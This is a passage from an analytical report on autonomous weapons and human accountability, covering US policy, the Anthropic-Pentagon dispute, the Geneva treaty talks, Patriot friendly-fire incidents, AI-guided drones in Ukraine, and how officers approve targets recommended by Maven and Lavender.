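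The 90 days ran out on 3 September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no revised text appears to have been published since. It is therefore unclear whether the Pentagon has loosened the senior review, widened the exemptions or only made the directive easier to read, which Horowitz thought would be useful. The department's plans for autonomous weapons have continued to grow. In October Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

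The order alarmed some senators, mostly for reasons other than who would be blamed for mistakes. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He warned that an incident could lead the United States to lose its bases or overflight rights in other countries, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. Gallego also told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision would make it easier to kill people and so easier to go to war. These arguments would apply even if a court could convict someone for every mistake.

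### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, though agencies can make exceptions for up to a year. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or to change it substantially without the government's approval. Commentators widely saw this as a response to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

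Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered a policy in January 2026 requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and a legal battle followed.

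Anthropic's main stated reason for its limit on weapons was safety. In a public statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence and offered to help make them more reliable. Better models would weaken this objection, but not the objection that nobody could be blamed for what the weapons do.

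Anthropic may also have feared for its reputation if Claude chose a wrong target. But it had less need than a civilian supplier for a human in the loop to protect it from lawsuits, because American law already gives military contractors strong defences against them. Fear of blame is a plausible additional motive for its refusal, but there is little evidence for it.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose without asking a supplier for permission. This is reasonable for a government, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and commanders cannot have a weapon fail in battle because of a contract term. But current law and policy do not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the US National Security Agency, writes that the dispute left open whether the company, the president,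 the courts or Congress should set the limits.

Outsiders argued more directly from accountability. In Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 says that the law of war depends on human decisions and on accountability for them, and that these decisions stop being meaningful if commanders do not know where a computer's information came from or how recent it is. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would not solve this problem, because a commander can approve every target using information that nobody has checked.

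The dispute's lesson for other suppliers is mainly commercial. A company risks losing government work if it insists on human approval, and may not be blamed if it sells the model and lets the customer decide. Horowitz asks what the United States gains by cutting itself off from one of the world's leading AI companies. The one-year exceptions suggest that the White House foresaw the difficulty.

### What Congress might require

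Congress could require human judgment by law, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill, as of June, would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, and the bill did not specify what that judgment would involve. An officer could therefore comply either by carefully considering each target or by approving a plan for a whole day of strikes.

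Other, more specific parts of the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. An incident report draws attention to the error itself, whether or not someone signed off on the attack. In the insurance example, blame for the error itself could make real human review worthwhile. The effect of the reporting requirement would depend on whether the Pentagon reported its mistakes candidly and whether members of Congress punished anyone for them.

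Senators gave various reasons for acting. Kirsten Gillibrand, who was behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Her moral objection to machines killing people would stand even if a general took full responsibility. Mike Rounds, a Republican, stressed that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to battle. The debate followed a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran, reportedly caused by outdated data. Horowitz saw an opportunity for Congress to establish in law that a human makes the decision to use force.

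### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block any agreement. In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

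The United States, Russia, China and Britain could all let this accountability principle pass because it restricts them little. A state can hold a commander responsible for a drone even if no one approves its targets, so it can endorse accountability while rejecting a duty to keep a human in the loop. Turning the principle into binding limits has been much harder.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before that November's review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control or accountability. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

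The conference ended before dawn on 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year while autonomous weapons enabled atrocities.

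The accountability argument was prominent enough to be the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, but it did not persuade the states that could block a treaty. ABC News attributes much of the obstruction to Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing these weapons. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to control its weapons. It has also claimed that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators. That is a safety argument, though it also suits a country at war that does not want outside restrictions.

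The United States has used a similar argument. Its government does not support a ban, and in 2018 it told the Geneva talks that automated target selection could make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less harmful to civilians. Officials have also said that the country may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Both the safety argument and the competitive one count against a permanent requirement for human approval. Campaigners also cite safety as a reason for keeping humans in control, so the dispute is about whether people or machines make worse mistakes.

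China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it said at the talks that a weapon was unacceptable if it was lethal, acted without human control throughout its mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and could learn to exceed what humans expected of it. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, China can support a prohibition that would barely restrict its own programmes, because an armed force could avoid the ban by adding an off switch, which few armies would want to do without.

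Britain has also opposed a new treaty, arguing that humanitarian law is already sufficient. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like "appropriate" in the American directive, this wording allows the involvement to happen well before the attack. The British policy gives more prominence to accountability than the directive does, and its principles require clearly established human responsibility for the outcomes of AI systems. Even so, the government has not concluded that a person must approve each target.

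The smaller states that wanted a treaty gave accountability more weight, but most of them are not leading developers of these weapons and had less to give up, so it is hard to tell how much accountability influenced their position. Stronger evidence of its influence would be a country that could build a weapon and wanted to use it, but gave it up because nobody could be held accountable for its mistakes. The Geneva talks have produced no clear example of this.

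### Human control of nuclear launch

Promises about nuclear weapons are firmer. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. The US Senate's 2027 defence bill, as it stood in June, would have barred the armed forces from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

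These pledges do not rely on a word like "appropriate", and accountability does not explain the difference well, because a leader who started a nuclear war by mistake might have no court or voters left to face. Avoiding accidental war is a much better explanation, since a single false launch could destroy the country that made it. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep authority over nuclear launches. They give up little advantage by promising to keep it, because a president usually has at least some minutes to react, while an air-defence gun may have only seconds.

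Carter describes similar safeguards for handling nuclear weapons. The bombs have coded locks, and two people with the same specialist qualification must be present whenever anyone moves, repairs or alters one. Even as defence secretary, he was not allowed to be alone with a nuclear weapon. The two-person rule puts a real human check on each step to prevent misuse. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the pattern in the insurance example, where careful review made most sense when one error could ruin whoever designed the process.

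The pledges are only political promises, and the one between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings that lead to it. If software wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond would formally be in control but might be unable to check the report.

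## Weapons that already select and attack targets

Since about 1980, warships have carried air-defence guns that can fire without human approval for each shot. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, count at least 89 militaries that use air-defence systems. These systems have a long record of human supervision, including cases where it failed, although most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns future machines.

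### How automatic air defence works

An air-defence radar detects an object and measures its course and speed. A computer compares these with the flight paths of known aircraft, and may also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. If the object looks like a threat, the computer works out where to intercept it. In manual or semi-automatic mode, the system waits for an operator to authorise the launch, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop".

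In automatic mode, many short-range systems reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target. In that time an operator would have to notice the alert, identify the object and decide whether the computer has made a mistake.

The US Army's Patriot missile system, which entered service in 1984, has more range and a little more time. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who began studying the system in the late 1970s, describes its history in *Patriot Wars*. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft fly. The Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, and Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle", meaning it handled ambiguous situations unreliably. The automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which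 operators could influence the system.

At first the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to manage step by step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was impressed. It then reduced crews' training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the Army's developers and trainers to be more cautious.

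### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

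The British inquiry listed many causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The Patriot's software used a very broad description of anti-radiation missiles, based on models from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

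A human therefore decided to fire on the Tornado, but had almost nothing to check the computer's answer against. After the accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley says they left the Patriots in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

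US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and that the centre ordered the launch. If Hawley's version is right, the new human check failed because the person in charge of it did not know, or had forgotten, what it did.

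The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two wrongful shootdowns amounted to roughly one in 20,000 flights, which might look excellent in a test report, but they were also two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable. The drone that destroyed the milk tanker could have the same problem, because even a very low error rate produces many wrongful attacks if harmless vehicles vastly outnumber launchers.

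### Who took the blame and what changed

Nobody seems to have faced serious punishment. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that no one had been charged or disciplined. In the F/A-18 case, according to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and a product of hindsight. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, so the recommendation was apparently not followed. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

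The recommended reprimand still fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. It was for a person who had moments to intervene, while the officials who had shortened the training and accepted the software's broad threat criteria were not at the controls that day.

The operating rules changed a lot despite the lack of punishment. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave a human outside the battery real power to refuse a launch. It also made the Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, though luckily no more of them came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

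The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army added an extra check on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and its personnel system moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley says the same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

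Some of the lost skill was a side effect of automation. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and their ability to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Air-defence units were supposedly under "positive human control" throughout. Hawley writes that no one clearly defined this requirement, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

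Friendly fire remains a problem for air defence. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to many problems, some of them systemic.

### How operators lost their role gradually

Bode and Watts argue that much the same happened to operators across air defence. They catalogued 28 systems used by at least 60 states, drawing on manufacturers' marketing, government publications, think-tank research and news reports. For each system, they looked for upgrades over time. They also looked at how quickly it responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough signs of how little an operator could do. Russia's S-400, for example, reportedly responds in nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets.

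Bode and Watts found that modest upgrades had gradually shifted the operator's job from active control to passive supervision. Faster computers left operators less time to think, and the ability to follow more targets left them less attention for each one. Governments did not have to announce that operators would stop making decisions. Bode and Watts describe the result as an emerging norm that such a small role is acceptable, which policymakers implicitly understand but rarely state.

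The catalogue has important limits, most of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. The systems' capabilities are often secret, and companies and governments use the word "autonomous" to mean different things. Rules of engagement are also secret, and an army may own a system with an automatic mode but never use it. Bode and Watts chose some of the systems because they had shot down airliners, and their detailed case studies are all failures, which can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. Their account of the Patriot relies heavily on Hawley, so it is only partly independent evidence. The Patriot also doesn't fully fit the gradual pattern, because using automatic mode in 1991 was a clear choice.

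The catalogue was not designed to measure whether fear of blame slowed these changes. But there was little political pressure. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested that Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun seemed to be under meaningful human control, because they attack munitions rather than people, work within tight limits and let a person override them. In 2014 a British minister told Parliament that a human authorised every weapon release, including by Phalanx. Phalanx also has an automatic mode, so that assurance is true only if switching the mode on counts as authorisation.

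When an air-defence crew kills civilians, blame can fall on the person at the controls. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 with a Tor-M1 missile system. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried to get permission from superiors, but could not reach them. An Iranian general said that any mistake had been made by "one of our members". Bode and Watts think the crew was probably using manual mode, but they argue that blaming human error distracts from how the technology and the organisation made the operator likely to fail.

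### Loitering munitions and drones that lose their pilots

Air-defence systems mostly wait for threats to approach, whereas a loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Israel's Harpy, which some analysts count among a "second wave" of autonomous weapons after guns like Phalanx, hunts for enemy radars, which are easy for a machine to recognise because they transmit signals. Whoever launches the Harpy picks the area to search, and the Harpy finds the particular radar. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, urged the British government to acknowledge that weapons with autonomous functions are already widely used around the world.

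In Ukraine, radio jamming has given both sides a strong reason to automate cheaper drones. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by watching live video from its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link between them, often as the drone nears its target, and the pilot then loses control.

Terminal guidance solves this by handing the last part of the flight to a computer on the drone. The pilot flies the drone near the target and locks on to it, then the software keeps the target in view and steers towards it. Longer-range drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

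AI guidance gives drones a large advantage. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said of a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". Trench Art reports that small short-range drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The technology is also easy to add. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* says the Ukrainian start-up NORDA Dynamics sells guidance modules that bolt on to cheap drones.

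One of the most advanced models is the Bumblebee, made by a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Ukranian Drones* describes an attack in which a soldier with the call sign Lipa flicked a switch to release a Bumblebee from human control. The drone lost its signal on the way down, kept adjusting its own course and exploded against the wall of a building that piloted drones had missed. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt anyone.

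A person chose the building as the target, but nobody could have called the drone back if civilians had appeared in the doorway during the descent. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a CSIS report as finding that Ukrainian operators can override autonomous functions at any time, but that cannot be true of a drone that has lost its link to its operator.

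### Attacks without human approval

Evidence of drones choosing human targets by themselves is much thinner. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, made public that June, that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes a Ukrainian drone maker, Kokhanovskyy, who said that the operators had no connection and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed."

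Small Wars Journal treats the test as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy may well know what happened, but a drone maker can also benefit from a reputation for advanced technology. A drone that sends back no video leaves little evidence, so the people who launched it, an investigator or a court would need another way to learn whom it had killed.

The main Russian case has physical evidence. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition software, which they could read. The software can show what the drone was able to look for, but it is weaker evidence that no pilot picked the target. Drones with terminal guidance, which steer themselves to a target a pilot has chosen, also carry recognition software, and Ukrainian investigators have an interest in exposing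 Russian methods.

Most accounts of the drones now in regular use describe less autonomy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that they typically do not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes an AI drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Jack, as saying that drones could track a target and guide themselves to it but were "not at full independent 'killer robot' level". Carey's claim that human approval for every attack is "effectively dead" therefore seems too strong for Ukraine, unless approval has to last until impact.

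The main reason given for keeping a person involved is that the software recognises targets poorly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* says that drones still need an operator to identify targets and cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human help. Jack was describing what the drones could not yet do, rather than a limit that programmers would respect once the software improved. The CSIS report summarised by The Decoder mentions legal, ethical and technical obstacles to full autonomy, and warns that nobody can see how the AI models reach their answers. Fear of blame could be part of the legal obstacle, but the report's emphasis on risky, opaque software suggests that unreliability matters at least as much.

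Ukrainian officials and manufacturers also have a reason to stress human control, because their country depends on foreign governments whose voters may dislike autonomous weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the issue as a conflict between ethics and survival. Political accountability may therefore affect what Ukrainians say about their drones more than how they use them.

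Poor target recognition also has military consequences. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) considers whether dummy targets can fool AI guidance. An army that wastes its drones on fake tanks has reason to keep a pilot watching even if no one will be held accountable for a mistake. Labour costs favour automation, though. Guidance software makes flying easier to learn, so units can train more operators. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) sees the war as pushing both sides towards removing the human.

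How well a machine recognises its target depends on where it is used. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where a child by the roadside could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his US Army Ranger platoon to fire at what several sources had told him was the enemy. Two Rangers were wounded, and he immediately told his commander that it was his responsibility. Yet he argues for keeping humans in control because of their judgement, not because they can be blamed. He is probably right about ground combat but too optimistic about the air, where the Patriot made its worst errors among thousands of friendly flights.

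### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is now building an organisation around weapons like these. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, with a target start date of 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) says that the armed services will create new career paths for autonomy specialists and that each will set up its own component of the command.

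Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are leading the preparations, set out the command's mission in a memo on 30 November. Vincent reports that they want it to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which broadly means making the enemy lose or spend more than the drones cost. They write that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

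The mission statement covers speed, scale and cost, and leaves who approves an attack to other rules, such as Directive 3000.09. An unmanned weapon can still have a remote pilot, so the command could in principle buy thousands of drones and keep a person choosing every target. But pilots are a large part of the cost of a drone attack, and a commander who has to win the cost exchange will always have a reason to use fewer of them. An ordinary service could quietly drop an autonomous weapon after a bad accident and spend the money on something else. That would be harder for a command that exists to field such weapons.

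The new command could also improve human control. Hawley complained that Patriot operators changed jobs before they became experts, and a career in robotics might keep people in the work long enough to learn when to distrust a machine. After a wrongful strike, Congress could more easily question a single four-star commander than officials scattered across several services. Whether this makes the commander cautious will depend on whether Congress asks about wrongful strikes as often as delays.

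### Why humans left some decisions and kept others

Lack of time best explains why the guns that defend ships fire automatically, so they are a poor test of whether blame keeps humans in control. But they show that a navy will accept automatic fire when the alternative is losing a ship.

The Patriot is a better test, because the Army had a usable semi-automatic mode and the rules became stricter after the accidents. Fear of killing friendly aircrew explains the change better than fear of punishment. The Air Force took over the decision to fire long before Central Command published its findings, and those findings led to no announced punishment. The new rule also gave someone outside the battery the authority to refuse, whereas an institution mainly worried about blame could have simply required another signature. Embarrassment over killing two British airmen may also have contributed to the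 change. But the Air Force could accept the restriction only because Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots defended.

Jamming best explains why Ukrainian and Russian pilots hand control to software in the last seconds of an attack, and the poor performance of recognition software best explains why people still choose most targets. That software is likely to improve, and whether pilots still choose targets then will be a more direct test of the claim that accountability pressure keeps humans in control. Competition and cost fit the evidence best in the case of the Autonomous Warfare Command.

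An army that fears condemnation could keep a human in control, or it could remove the human and keep that secret. The second may have happened with the Terminator test. If the test took place, the public did not hear of it for about two years. Armies keep new weapons secret for ordinary military reasons, but Tom's Hardware suggests that the delay may reflect the gravity of what the drones did.

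## How people approve targets that software recommends

Armies that use AI heavily still usually have an officer approve each target, but software now does much of the earlier work, such as searching images, combining reports and ranking possible targets. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven is a decision-support system, so people still approve its targets, but their approval may or may not be a real decision.

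### From data to a strike in Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a newly spotted target, such as a missile launcher, moves through the system:

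1. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals feed data into a single map. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision software finds possible targets and puts a yellow box around each one.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the software's label.
4. An operator selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike.
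5. The operator orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Drones and other sensors show the result.

People can stop the process when they check the label, select the target or order the strike. Checking the label is important because the software makes many mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The software has improved since then, but at 60% an analyst would have to correct 400 of every 1,000 labels.

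Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An official at the US agency that analyses satellite images told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

A building that has stood for years usually goes through a slower process. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and a particular office is responsible for updating each entry. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains that staff nominate targets from such lists, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves them. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders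 for individual units, according to Defense One (2026). Reviewers normally recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

Maven speeds up this route too. The Post reports that during the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One writes that Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. Directive 3000.09 doesn't go that far, but Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has made a similar promise in public, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". When the target is a fixed building, the person making that decision depends heavily on whoever last updated the database.

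### One target every 86 seconds

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS describes that total as ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace later slowed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

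The 86 seconds is the average gap between targets across the whole force, not the time somebody had to check each one. Many people can review different targets at the same time. Similarly, a supermarket with 30 busy tills may finish serving a customer every ten seconds, even though each cashier spends five minutes on each customer.

We estimate the time each reviewer has per target by multiplying 86 seconds by the number of people reviewing at once, then dividing by the number who must review each target. Twenty reviewers who each handled their own targets would have about 29 minutes per target. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer all had to review every target, each would have less than ten minutes with 20 people reviewing at once, and more than an hour and a half with 200.

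This extra time is lost if a single commander has to approve every target on the day. Even without sleep, that commander would have 86 seconds for each, however many analysts are working below. But officers can approve fixed targets long before a war begins. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building target lists, and even 3,000 hours spread over 1,000 targets would be three hours each. We therefore cannot tell from the rate of strikes whether the approvals were nominal. We would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they refused.

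Figures from exercises give more reason for concern. In 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Much of the work Maven saved was drudgery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it.

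If that was true of the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 could then do only a third as much analysis per target, even if Maven did all the collecting. The estimate is rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely and many of the 2,000 probably had other jobs. Still, a smaller staff keeping up with a larger one is not enough evidence for CSIS's view that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

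### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known claim that people approve targets in only seconds concerns Israel. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been involved in using AI to find targets during the war.

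By their account, Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked about 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the target was a man, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

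The sources also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would catch only the women among them. On this account, the approvals were nominal, since the officers had neither the time nor the information to find most of the errors.

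The army denied the report, saying that it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to check independently whether each target was lawful. Part of this is compatible with what the officers said. A database that combines intelligence could also produce a score, and a rule requiring an independent check is little evidence of how long people spent on it. But the army and the officers contradict each other on whether software identified people as militants.

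Six insiders gave similar accounts, which is substantial evidence, especially because some described their own conduct. But readers cannot verify who they are, and they may have seen only certain units or the most frantic weeks. The army could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of when officers opened and approved each file.

The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) reports defence analyst Dr Withington's view that a human is always needed in the command cycle to take responsibility for a decision. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name would have met that requirement.

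### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of the adjoining Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images examined by the Post show that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

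An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the analyst recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Commanders never saw the note. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late.

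Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Staff reportedly used images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. A careful look at those images should have raised doubts, so their age alone does not explain the mistake.

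Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school in Minab. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development software.

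Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command used it.

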